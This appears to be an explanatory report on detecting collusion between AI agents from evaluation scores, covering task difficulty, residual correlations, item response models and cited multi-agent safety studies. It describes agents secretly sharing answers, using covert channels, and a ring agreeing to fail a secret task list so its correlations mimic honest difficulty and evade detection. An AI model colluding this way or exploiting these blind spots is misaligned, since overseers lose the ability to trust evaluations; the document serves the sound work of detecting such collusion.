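# Can collusion be detected from score correlation alone when honest agents are evaluated on the same tasks?

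## What is being asked: scores, correlation and collusion

Operators of AI evaluations commonly give several agents the same tasks and score each agent on each one, usually relying on the agents to work separately. Hammond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that many approaches to AI safety depend on AI systems not cooperating. One is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. Agents that secretly share answers or agree to go easy on one another undermine these approaches. An operator who sees two agents' scores rise and fall together may well suspect them of colluding.

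Correlated scores alone cannot show that agents colluded. Honest agents, meaning those that have no agreement or communication with one another about the tasks, also pass the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, so an operator should expect high correlation between many pairs of them. To establish collusion, the operator needs to know how similar honest agents' scores are on those tasks, and also needs evidence from outside the scores, such as records of communication or an experiment that separates the agents.

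### The score table

A score is the number or pass/fail mark an agent receives on one task. The scores from an evaluation fill a table with one row per agent and one column per task. In this invented example, 1 stands for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
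| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All four agents have the same total score, so the totals don't show that A and D passed exactly the same tasks while A and C have only one pass in common. Correlation measures whether two quantities vary together, so it needs several paired observations, and one total per agent gives only one pair (3 and 3). An operator who has kept only a leaderboard of totals therefore cannot compute a correlation between two agents. Running the whole evaluation many times would produce several totals per agent, but each run would then count as one observation, just as a task does.

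Score correlation is the Pearson correlation between two agents' scores across a set of tasks. Write aₜ and bₜ for the scores of agents A and B on task t, and ā and b̄ for their average scores. Then

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √[ Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(bₜ − b̄)² ]

where each sum runs over the tasks. The top line grows when both agents do better than their own average on the same tasks, and the bottom line rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

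A and B both average 0.6. A's deviations from its average are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6; B's are 0.4, 0.4, −0.6, 0.4 and −0.6. Multiplying the deviations task by task gives 0.16, 0.16, −0.24, −0.24 and 0.36, which sum to 0.20. Each agent's squared deviations sum to 1.20, so r = 0.20/1.20, or about 0.17. The same calculation gives −0.67 for A and C and exactly 1 for A and D. An agent that passes every task has no variation in its scores, so its correlation with any other agent is undefined. This limits the use of correlation on benchmarks where strong models pass nearly every task.

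### From a correlation to a test

Whether the perfect correlation between A and D is suspicious depends on how often two honest agents would produce it. The null hypothesis, which is the claim a statistical test tries to reject, is that the two agents do not collude. To test it, the operator has to predict the distribution of similarity between two agents that do not collude. This distribution is the honest baseline.

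A crude baseline assumes that each honest agent passes three of the five tasks and that chance alone decides which three. There are ten ways to choose three tasks from five, so D would have the same results as A one time in ten. A test that flags every pair with r = 1 would then have a false positive rate (the share of honest pairs it flags as colluding) of 10 percent. A test needs many tasks to make such chance matches rare. If each agent instead passes twelve of twenty tasks, there are 125,970 possible rows, and an exact match by chance is very unlikely.

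Adding more tasks does not correct a wrong baseline, however, and this one is calculated as if every task were equally hard. Suppose tasks 1 to 3 are easy and every honest agent has a 95 percent chance of passing each, while tasks 4 and 5 are hard and the chance is 5 percent. Two honest agents now produce identical rows about 61 percent of the time, and the same rule flags most honest pairs.

The agents in this second version still work entirely separately. Their scores are conditionally independent, which means that once the stated common causes are fixed, one agent's score gives no information about another's. The common cause here is task difficulty. If an observer knows that task 1 is easy, learning that A passed it leaves B's chance at 95 percent, but if the observer doesn't know how hard the task is, A's pass is a reason to expect B to pass too. An operator who looks only at the raw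 correlation across tasks is like the observer who doesn't know the difficulty, because the raw correlation doesn't account for it.

The power of a test is the probability that it flags a colluding pair. An operator can lower the false positive rate by requiring a more extreme correlation, but this usually reduces power. If two agents share the answer to only one task out of twenty, r may hardly change, and a strict test will probably miss them.

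In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) test whole groups of agents. Their null hypothesis is that nobody colludes, and their alternative is that at least one subgroup does. They apply their tests to the models' internal activations, but one requirement also applies to tests on scores. "No collusion" covers many possible situations, and a test's stated false positive rate must hold in all of them. An operator who cannot rule out unequal difficulty in the example above therefore has to plan for the 61 percent. Rose and colleagues also know of no single test that has the greatest power against every possible colluding subgroup, so choosing a test involves guessing how the agents collude.

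Mistakes in building the null hypothesis can produce a false finding. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) analysed the edit logs of a small German wiki that AI agents had used as a message board, to test whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than they would if the agents' names were shuffled at random. The first version of the analysis included only pairs of edits by different agents. All 2,286,667 pairs therefore counted towards coordination, and the test returned a p-value of about 0.0005 regardless of what the agents had done. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.) The corrected test deviated from chance in the opposite direction, towards single agents making runs of edits, even though the agents had demonstrably relayed information to each other. Murtuza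 warns that such a test has limited power to detect moderate coordination between agents. Even with a sound baseline, then, a test can miss real coordination if the chosen statistic does not capture it.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion in an evaluation is coordination between agents to gain an advantage, against the evaluation's rules or its operator's interests. Similarity alone is not collusion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a run in which agents built on the same model all started at once, and 18 of 30 gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic attributes such matches to agents acting alike because they have the same model, context and surrounding software.

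Permitted cooperation is not collusion either, although it may affect the scores in the same way. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language-model agents in two games a secret message channel or secret strategic hints, available only to a consenting pair. For comparison, they offered analysis and guidance tools open to every player on equal terms. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, refused every secret tool when the offer described it as unfair and accepted every open one. The offers differ in who may have the help, which a table of results does not record. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, list distinguishing beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion among the field's open problems.

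Copying from a common source is a harder case. Two agents may each find the same leaked answer key on the web and copy from it. Their scores will agree closely and both have cheated, but they have not coordinated. An operator would be right to disqualify both for cheating but wrong to report collusion.

Published definitions of collusion disagree on several points, including whether it requires communication, and these disagreements affect what scores could prove. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the economics, defines collusion as a coordinated strategy by which firms raise their joint profits, usually at consumers' expense. This covers both explicit collusion, where firms communicate about the strategy, and tacit collusion, where they adapt to one another without communicating about it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that legal standards, by contrast, require an agreement,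 which makes tacit coordination without communication generally lawful.

According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), courts have declined to punish tacit collusion alone partly because they find it hard to distinguish from independent decisions by firms that take their rivals into account. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of two neighbouring petrol stations: when one changes its price, the other may soon follow. US antitrust law does not prohibit firms from raising prices together in response to each other or to an external shock. Score tables present a similar difficulty, because a hard task can lower two agents' scores together just as a shock such as a jump in the price of oil can raise both stations' prices.

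Writers on AI agents mostly side with the economists. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines collusion as secret collaboration that breaks or circumvents the designer's rules, but allows it to arise tacitly, through observation and imitation. Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion will hold for agents whose communication may look nothing like human communication. A definition based on messages would also leave out cases an operator cares about, since agents can coordinate without sending any.

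Definitions of collusion also differ on the role of intent. Hammond and colleagues observe that it may be hard to attribute an intent to collude to simple systems such as trading algorithms. Zeng and Rudzicz define collusion by utilities, which measure how well each agent does: collusion makes the members of an alliance better off and the others worse off, regardless of intent. The investigators of the German wiki, whose definition Murtuza reports, refer to the developers' intentions rather than the agents': agents collude when they cooperate for an advantage on their task "in a way their developers did not intend". In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found what they call "collusion on paper": agents planned in text to collude but then often chose non-collusive actions. Such plans leave little or no trace in the results, so a score-based test has almost nothing to detect.

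The last disagreement is about harm. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses "collusion" only for outcomes in which agents earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, where each does the best it can given what the others do, and a third party ends up worse off than at that equilibrium. Nakamura and colleagues measure harm directly, counting a coalition as colluding if its choices lower the objective that the system is meant to serve by at least a set amount compared with normal operation. *Learning to Charge More* reports that the economist Harrington would look beyond high prices to the strategies that firms use. According to *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018), economists treat collusion as a market outcome, while the law examines how competitors reach it.

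This last contrast, between defining collusion by its outcome and by its means, matters most for score correlation because scores are outcomes. If collusion is defined by outcome, scores are direct evidence of it, but only once somebody has established what the outcome would have been without collusion. Under a definition by means, scores are circumstantial evidence however extreme they are, because they don't show how the agents produced them. The definition adopted above requires neither messages nor proof of intent, but it does require coordination, so it is partly a definition by means.

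### The inference in four premises

An operator who reasons from "these scores are unusually similar" to "these agents coordinated" relies on four premises:

1. Agents that collude have more similar scores than honest agents do.
2. The operator can know how similar honest agents' scores are on these tasks.
3. The scores of this particular pair are more similar than that.
4. Nothing except coordination explains the excess.

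If all four hold, the pair coordinated. Whether they also colluded depends on the evaluation's rules, the operator's interests, and whether the coordination brought an advantage.

Of the four premises, only the claim that this pair exceeds the honest level can be settled by calculation, and the operator first needs a trustworthy figure for that level. The first premise, that colluders have more similar scores, is an assumption about how they behave, and two agents that divided the tasks between them could be an exception. The fourth, that nothing else explains the excess, is the most demanding because it covers every rival cause, including those the operator has not thought of. Hammond and colleagues describe correlation between agents' decisions as necessary but not sufficient for the agents to be working together, because it can come from a common cause as well as from communication. The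 possibility of a common cause puts the fourth premise in doubt, while calling correlation necessary tends to grant the first, perhaps too readily. Each premise can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test, and the natural place to begin is with honest agents that have only their tasks in common.

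## Why honest agents' scores correlate on shared tasks

Differences in task difficulty make honest agents' scores correlate, and the correlation is stronger when those differences are large compared with everything else that affects a score.

### Graded scores

Suppose each task earns a mark between 0 and 100. The simplest model of such marks adds four parts:

score = overall average + agent effect + task effect + noise

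The agent effect is how far an agent scores above or below the average across all tasks. The task effect is how much easier or harder a task is than average, and it is the same for every agent. Noise is whatever remains, and the model assumes that one honest agent's noise is unrelated to another's.

The covariance of two agents' scores is the average, over tasks, of the product of their deviations from their own averages. It is the top line of the Pearson formula divided by the number of tasks. An agent effect is the same on every task, so it cannot contribute. The two agents' noise terms are unrelated and cancel out on average. Only the task effect appears in both agents' scores, so the covariance equals the variance of the task effects, σ²_task. Each agent's own variance is σ²_task + σ²_noise, and therefore

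r = σ²_task / (σ²_task + σ²_noise)

If the task effects have three times the variance of the noise, two honest agents' scores correlate at 0.75. This correlation doesn't depend on ability, so the scores of a strong agent and a weak one correlate as highly as those of two equally able agents.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same set of calls. The models gave the scores instead of receiving them, but the arithmetic is the same. In one breakdown, systematic differences between the models' providers accounted for 33.4 percent of the variance and 32.2 percent was residual, which leaves 34.4 percent for the calls themselves. The provider share corresponds to the agent effect and drops out, so the formula gives a correlation of 34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2), or about 0.52.

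An operator can estimate the same ratio from a full table of k agents' scores. The standard formula, which *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses to compare judges, is (MS_task − MS_error) / (MS_task + (k − 1) × MS_error). MS_task is k times the variance of the tasks' average scores, and MS_error is the mean square of the residuals after subtracting the task and agent averages. The result describes the typical pair of agents, with any colluding pairs included in the estimate.

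"Noise" in this model includes both luck, which changes from run to run, and an agent's particular strength or weakness on a task, which doesn't. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) models a score as depending jointly on the system, the test item and the judge that grades it, and uses three runs because a single run cannot separate the three-way interaction from run-to-run variation. Two agents with the same training may share task-specific strengths, in which case their noise terms are correlated.

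The grader also affects the correlation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models graded answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7 percent of the variance in their grades came from differences between runs on the same question. This randomness lowers the correlation between honest agents' scores. A grader that is consistently harsh on one task raises it, because marking every agent down on that task makes the task effects larger.

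### Pass/fail scores

Pass/fail scores need a slightly different derivation. Take equally able honest agents, and write p for the probability that any one of them passes a given task. Two agents working separately both pass that task with probability p². Over the whole set of tasks, they both pass at a rate equal to the average of p². If their scores were unrelated, the rate would be the square of the average p. The gap between these two quantities is, by definition, the variance of p, so

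covariance = Var(p)

A pass/fail score with average p̄ has variance p̄(1 − p̄), which makes the correlation r = Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

Suppose an evaluation draws its tasks at random from a large pool. Honest agents pass half the tasks in the pool with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average pass probability is 0.5, and each task's probability differs from that by 0.4, so the variance across tasks is 0.4² = 0.16. Dividing this by the variance of one agent's pass/fail scores, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.64 between two agents' scores, even though the agents don't communicate.

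Eckhardt and Lee proved this result for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Engineers of critical systems such as flight control had hoped that programs written separately to the same specification would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee showed that such programs fail independently only if the probability of failure is the same for practically every input. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats this probability as the input's "difficulty". Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time rather than the 25 percent expected under independence, a correlation of 0.04.

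Eckhardt and Lee's theorem describes the average over randomly chosen pairs of programs. They note that two particular programs might fail on entirely separate inputs, so the correlation between two honest agents can be well below the average.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that when agents differ in ability, the covariance of their scores equals the covariance of their expected scores on the tasks. Suppose a weaker agent passes the easy tasks above with probability 0.5 and the hard ones with probability 0.1. Its correlation with one of the stronger agents is about 0.35, so the correlation between honest agents can differ from pair to pair within the same evaluation. Miller expects scores to correlate positively "even across unrelated models" and treats this as an advantage, because it makes the estimated difference between two models' average scores more precise.

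### The same correlation from copying

Suppose the tasks are all equally hard instead of mixed, so that an agent working alone passes each one with probability 0.5. Agent A works alone. Agent B copies A's result on a random 64 percent of tasks and works alone on the rest. Both pass when A passes (0.5) and B either copies (0.64) or works alone and passes (0.36 × 0.5), so the probability that both pass is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. By the same reasoning, both fail 41 percent of the time, and they split on the remaining 18 percent. The correlation is again 0.64.

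The honest agents with mixed tasks produce exactly these figures. Both pass an easy task with probability 0.81 and a hard one with probability 0.01, which averages to 0.41. Both fail on another 41 percent of tasks, and one passes while the other fails on the remaining 18 percent.

If the operator has only the two columns of scores and doesn't know which tasks are hard, the two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that any given pair of columns is as probable under one as under the other. Any statistic computed from the columns therefore has the same distribution in either case, so neither a more sophisticated statistic than the correlation nor more tasks would help.

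### What a third agent adds

An honest third agent, C, can distinguish varying task difficulty from copying. If the tasks vary in difficulty, C finds the same ones hard, and its scores correlate at 0.64 with those of both A and B. If the tasks are equally hard and B copies A, the correlation between C's scores and those of each other agent is zero. The probabilities of the joint results are as follows.

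| Results | Tasks vary in difficulty | B copies A |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 36.5% | 20.5% |
| All three fail | 36.5% | 20.5% |
| A and B agree, C differs | 9% | 41% |
| A and B differ | 18% | 18% |

When A and B agree, C also agrees with them 89 percent of the time if task difficulty is the cause, and 50 percent of the time if copying is the cause. A few dozen tasks would usually be enough to distinguish the two causes. With many honest agents, the operator could estimate each task's difficulty and adjust for it before comparing A with B.

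The argument depends on C being honest. Suppose that all tasks are equally hard, but every agent in the evaluation, including C, has agreed to try to fail the tasks on a secret list, which contains a random half of them. Each agent passes a listed task with probability 0.1 and an unlisted one with probability 0.9. The scores of any two agents then have a correlation of 0.64, and the joint results of any number of agents have the same probabilities as those of honest agents facing easy and hard tasks. Only an agent outside the ring could expose the collusion, because its scores would not follow the list.

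*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) describes a version of this problem without collusion. The researchers trained models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. When the researchers estimated the difficulty of each case from the random forests alone, they mistook the forests' shared errors for difficulty, and the correlation beyond difficulty fell to the level of noise. The correlation appeared as they added other types of model. Similarly, OpenAI's language models seemed uncorrelated on multiple-choice questions until the researchers included models from other developers in the analysis.

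### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti's theorem on exchangeable sequences explains why a secret list can look exactly like task difficulty. Consider the results of agent 1, agent 2, agent 3 and so on for a single task. This sequence is exchangeable if reordering any finite number of results leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, "the first two pass and the third fails" must be exactly as probable as "the first fails and the next two pass".

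By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence of passes and fails behaves as if a hidden pass probability for the task were first drawn at random, and each agent then passed or failed independently with that probability. The theorem doesn't identify what determines the hidden probability, which could be the task's difficulty or, equally well, a secret instruction to fail the task.

Exchangeability fails when B copies A and C works alone. Swapping B and C then changes the probabilities, because A agrees with B 82 percent of the time and with C only 50 percent. The third-agent comparison detects collusion through this asymmetry, which may be absent if the whole population colludes.

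The sequence must also be infinite, or at least extendable to any length. Two agents can be exchangeable when one passes exactly when the other fails, but no hidden probability could produce their results. Their results have a negative covariance, whereas agents that pass independently with a shared hidden probability have a covariance equal to the variance of that probability, which cannot be negative. The pair's pattern cannot extend even to a third agent, because at least two of any three agents must agree. The theorem holds approximately for a finite group of agents from a much larger exchangeable population.

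Jo and colleagues prove a related result that needs neither condition, but allows each agent its own hidden probability of passing each task. Any pattern of passes and fails among any number of agents is then compatible with conditional independence, because the hidden probabilities could all be 0 or 1. For A and B, 41 percent of tasks would be certain passes for both, 41 percent certain fails for both, and the rest certain passes for only one of them. Given these probabilities, one agent's result provides no further information about the other's.

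If task difficulty can follow any pattern, honest agents can produce even correlations that look like copying. Suppose B and C each copy A on 64 percent of a set of equally hard tasks. Both then correlate with A at 0.64 but with each other at only 0.41, so A looks like the source. Honest agents could produce the same figures if A passed every easy task and failed every hard one, while B and C passed 82 percent of the easy tasks and 18 percent of the hard ones. An operator who accepts any pattern of difficulty as an innocent explanation can therefore never detect collusion from pass/fail scores. A usable test has to assume that only some patterns of difficulty are possible, and its result then depends on whether that assumption is true.

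### The common cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general point as a principle, published posthumously in 1956. If two events occur together more often than they would if they were independent, then one causes the other or they share an earlier common cause. A common cause must make each event more probable, and the two events must be conditionally independent given its presence or absence. Philosophers say that such a cause "screens off" one event from the other.

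*Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) gives figures for Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe whose two leading actors usually eat together. Their food is tainted one night in ten. Each actor falls seriously ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is ill on 17 percent of nights, and both are ill on 7.3 percent, compared with 2.9 percent if the illnesses were unrelated. When both are ill, the probability that they ate tainted food is about 88 percent, so a cause that explains the general pattern may not have operated on a particular night. Similarly, an operator who knows that two agents sometimes copy cannot conclude that they copied on any one task where they agree.

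By this principle, if the scores of agents A and B are correlated, B may have copied A, A may have copied B, or something earlier may have influenced both. That earlier influence could be the difficulty of the tasks, but it could also be an agreement the agents made before the evaluation, so finding a common cause does not rule out collusion.

The main objection to the common cause principle comes from quantum mechanics, where measurements on entangled particles correlate although neither measurement seems to cause the other. The encyclopedia entry *Common Cause Principle* explains that no single common cause can account for these correlations across different directions of measurement. Such a cause would imply Bell's inequality, a limit on the correlations that quantum mechanics violates. The objection has little practical force for evaluations, because correlated test scores can be explained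 without entanglement.

The philosopher Elliott Sober offered a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle that correlated events have a common cause if neither causes the other. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they correlate across years without any plausible common cause. Defenders of the principle reply that successive years are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the correlation doesn't reveal an underlying probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply may also rule out Reichenbach's own example of actors falling ill, since an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow. Similarly, if two isolated agents receive equally hard tasks in the same order and each improves with practice, both will do better on the later tasks, and their scores will correlate.

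### Why a cut-off does not carry over

The correlation between honest agents' scores comes from the tasks, so an operator can change it by changing the tasks. The table below applies the pass/fail formula to pools that are half easy and half hard. In every row, the agents pass half of the tasks on average, so their expected total scores are the same.

| Chance of passing an easy task | Chance of passing a hard task | Honest correlation |
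|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

With a cut-off of 0.8 and a long enough list of tasks, an operator would flag most honest pairs in the 0.95 row and nearly all in the 0.99 row. On the uniform tasks of the top row, the same cut-off would usually miss an agent that copied 70 percent of its results, because the correlation on those tasks equals the share copied. If an operator takes tasks that every agent passes with probability 0.5 and adds an equal number that nobody can fail, the correlation between honest agents rises from zero to one third.

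Averaging more runs per question also raises the correlation between honest agents' scores. Miller considers a case in which the probability of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and shows how averaging repeated answers reduces noise. His figures imply that two equally able agents' scores have a correlation of K/(K + 2) when each score is the average of K runs, which is one third for a single run and 0.8 for eight. He also warns against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In his true/false example, an agent at a temperature of zero always passes the questions where its probability of passing was above one half and always fails the rest, so two honest agents with the same probabilities would have identical scores.

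Published correlations vary accordingly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues averaged about eight runs per agent and task, on tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 both passed practically all of the shortest tasks, but they passed only 4 and 7 percent, respectively, of the eight-hour research tasks. The average correlation between two models' success rates, across all models, was about 0.73. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports rank correlations, which equal Pearson's for pass/fail scores, of 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs of four models on multiple-choice questions. A cut-off of 0.6 would have flagged none of those pairs, but it would have flagged a pair with the average correlation in the software evaluation.

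## Testing for dependence after the task is accounted for

An operator can control for difficulty by comparing scores only on tasks that are equally hard. If honest agents pass easy tasks with probability 0.9 and hard ones with probability 0.1, their scores correlate at 0.64 overall but at zero within each class of task.

Suppose B now copies A's result on a random 30 percent of tasks and works alone on the rest. The raw correlation rises only from 0.64 to about 0.75. Two honest agents would have nearly the same correlation if they passed 93 percent of the easy tasks and 7 percent of the hard ones, so a small error in estimating difficulty could make us miss the copying or suspect it where there is none. Among easy tasks alone, or hard tasks alone, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.30, which is the share of results that B copied.

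Much of this evidence comes from unexpected results, in which both agents fail an easy task or both pass a hard one. The copying raises the share of easy tasks that both fail, and the share of hard tasks that both pass, from 1 to 3.7 percent each. In an evaluation with 100 tasks of each kind, the operator should expect about seven of these shared results instead of two.

Operators rarely know which tasks belong to which class, so they have to estimate difficulty. Residual correlation is the correlation that remains between two agents' scores after the operator subtracts the estimated effects of task and agent.

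### Estimating difficulty from the scores

For graded scores, the operator can use fixed effects, meaning one estimated constant for each task and one for each agent:

1. Subtract each task's average score from every agent's score on that task.
2. Average what remains for each agent, and subtract that too.
3. Correlate the two agents' remainders, or residuals, across the tasks.

The task averages here include the two suspected agents' scores. To avoid this, the operator can calculate each task's pass rate among the other agents, group tasks with similar pass rates, and correlate the pair's scores within each group.

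With pass/fail scores, subtracting averages can fail to remove all of the effect of difficulty, because an easier task does not help every agent equally. Suppose A and B are the only strong agents, and all the others pass easy tasks with probability 0.5 and hard ones with probability 0.1. A and B do much better than the task average on easy tasks but no better on hard ones. Even after the operator also subtracts each agent's own average, the residuals of A and B correlate at about 0.31, although both agents are honest. Copying 30 percent of results would produce nearly the same correlation.

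Item response models, which come from educational testing, deal with this by modelling the probability of success. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes how researchers apply them to language models. The simplest is the Rasch model, in which p is the probability that an agent passes a task:

log[p / (1 − p)] = θ + β

Here θ is the agent's overall ability and β is the task's easiness. A two-parameter model replaces θ with aθ, where a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong agents from weak ones. In the example above, only the easy tasks separate strong agents from weak ones, so the two-parameter model fits but the Rasch model doesn't. After fitting a model to the whole table, the operator subtracts each predicted probability from the actual score of 0 or 1 and correlates the two agents' residuals.

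The correlation left after accounting for the task can depend on the statistical model used. Jo and colleagues analysed 72 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 451 models on another 11,994. When they controlled only for each language model's accuracy, the residuals correlated strongly across models. Adding question difficulty to the item response model shrank these correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

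### Correlations that the correction creates

Removing difficulty can itself make honest agents' residuals correlate. If the operator subtracts the average of all n agents, the residuals on each task sum to zero, so when one agent's is high the others' must on average be low. For honest agents whose noise has variance σ², the covariance of two residuals is −σ²/n and the variance of each is σ²(1 − 1/n). The correlation is therefore

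r = −1/(n − 1)

With five honest agents this is −0.25, and with 100 it is −0.01. An operator who compares five agents' residual correlations with zero will miss some copying, because copying must first raise the correlation by 0.25 to reach zero. Item response models have a similar bias. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, notes that the psychometrician Yen gave the same formula as an approximation for n test items.

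Leaving the pair out of the average reverses the bias. Both residuals then contain the same random error from the other n − 2 agents' scores, so their correlation is +1/(n − 1). With five honest agents, the correlation is −0.25 if the operator subtracts the average of all five and +0.25 if the average leaves out the pair.

Pass/fail scores have the same problem. Suppose the operator labels each task in the first example easy or hard by the majority result of one or more honest reference agents. Some labels will be wrong, so an honest pair's scores will still correlate within each class. The correlation is 0.39 with one reference agent, 0.16 with three, and 0.06 with five. Adding tasks does not reduce it, because the operator knows no more about how hard each task is.

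Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, studied how large a residual correlation should count as evidence. Yen's Q3 is the residual correlation between two test items across the people who answered them, so in an evaluation agents take the place of items and tasks take the place of people. Researchers had used cut-offs anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, often without a reason. Christensen and colleagues simulated 204 combinations of test length, number of people and other settings, with 10,000 data sets for each and no dependence in any of them. The largest residual correlation that chance produced fell as the number of people grew and rose with the number of items, so no single cut-off suited every case. They recommend finding a cut-off for each data set by simulation, a method known as the parametric bootstrap. For two agents it would work as follows:

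1. Fit an item response model to the real table of scores.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate thousands of tables in which the agents work independently.
3. Estimate difficulty and ability afresh from each simulated table, and record the pair's residual correlation.
4. Flag the real pair only if its residual correlation is higher than, say, 95 percent of the simulated ones.

The simulated agents go through the same estimation as the real ones, so their correlations contain the same artefacts. But the simulation can be no more accurate than its model, which the operator may have fitted partly to colluders' scores.

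### Colluders in the reference group

A large ring can distort the baseline enough to make honest agents look more suspicious than colluders. Suppose eight of ten agents collude on a set of graded tasks, so that the noise in any two of their scores correlates at 0.30, and the other two are honest. The ring dominates the task averages, so subtracting those averages removes most of what its members share. Any two colluders then have a residual correlation of about −0.08, while the two honest agents have one of +0.06 because the same ring noise has been subtracted from both their scores.

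Small rings distort the task averages less. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) studied 123 people who rated products on a scale from 1 to 10. Thirty-six of them later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of 2 to 11 members, where most members copied one person's ratings with small changes. The researchers subtracted each task's average, colluders included, and flagged pairs whose remaining ratings had a cosine similarity above 0.85. Cosine similarity resembles a correlation but does not subtract each rater's own average. The method found about 95 percent of the colluders. About one in seven of the people it flagged had not admitted to colluding, although some of them may have done so.

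The colluders shifted the averages that the method subtracts by at least 5.3 percent on half of the 20 tasks, and by 17.9 percent on one. Counting each detected group as a single rater cut the largest shift to under 3 percent, so an operator could find the obvious groups first and then re-estimate difficulty without them. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues limit their method to matters of opinion. They warn that on tasks with right answers it may flag people merely for answering correctly, much as subtracting averages makes two strong agents look alike in the example above.

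### What a single difficulty number misses

Two honest agents can also share a weakness that the operator has not measured. Suppose half the tasks are in law and half in mathematics, and A and B each pass 80 percent of the law tasks and 20 percent of the mathematics tasks. The other agents have different strengths, and half of them pass each task, so every task has the same estimated difficulty. A's and B's residuals then correlate at 0.36, more than in the copying example. If the operator knows the subjects and compares the agents within each one, the correlation disappears. Other shared weaknesses, such as trouble with long instructions, may have no label in the data.

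Agents' residuals can correlate even if the agents keep no memory between tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that for such a model, success on one item may help predict success on another after allowing for overall ability, because both items may depend on another factor. If two agents share a strength or weakness in that factor, their residuals correlate.

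The amount of dependence such factors leave behind varies with the method. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) compared ways to estimate university course difficulty from students' grades. In simulated data with two underlying abilities, subtracting averages left dependence in an average of 123.7 of 190 course pairs. An item response model with two abilities reduced this to 46.4 pairs, still more than in the data with one ability.

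Measured features can help locate the cause of the remaining dependence. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) examined a judge that marked language-model answers against lists of criteria. After allowing for the quality of each answer, the paper found dependence between the most similarly worded criteria 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points more often than in bootstrap simulations. For the least similar criteria, the difference was at most 0.7 points. An operator could likewise check whether two agents' residuals agree mainly on one kind of task. That would point to a shared skill, though colluders might also copy only on one kind of task.

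Adding more abilities to the model can also hide collusion. Jo and colleagues show that residual correlations tend towards zero as the number of abilities grows, whatever produced them. If colluding agents secretly agreed on a list of tasks to fail, a sufficiently flexible model would represent those shared failures as one more ability that the agents lack.

When Jo and colleagues fitted two abilities to the 451 language models, the models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to developers and model families than to skills such as mathematics or reading. The researchers therefore argue that the second ability should not count as an innocent explanation. They advise analysts to decide on theoretical grounds what the null hypothesis may explain, and then to check whether the finding holds under other reasonable choices.

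### Bajari and Ye's tests for bid rigging

Economists face the same problem when they look for cartels, because honest firms also bid high on expensive contracts. In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye (2003) derived tests from a model of competitive bidding. In the model, several firms submit sealed bids for a contract, and the lowest bidder wins at the price it bid. Each firm knows its own cost but not its rivals'. It also knows the public factors that affect everyone's costs, such as each firm's distance from the site. It chooses the bid that maximises its expected profit.

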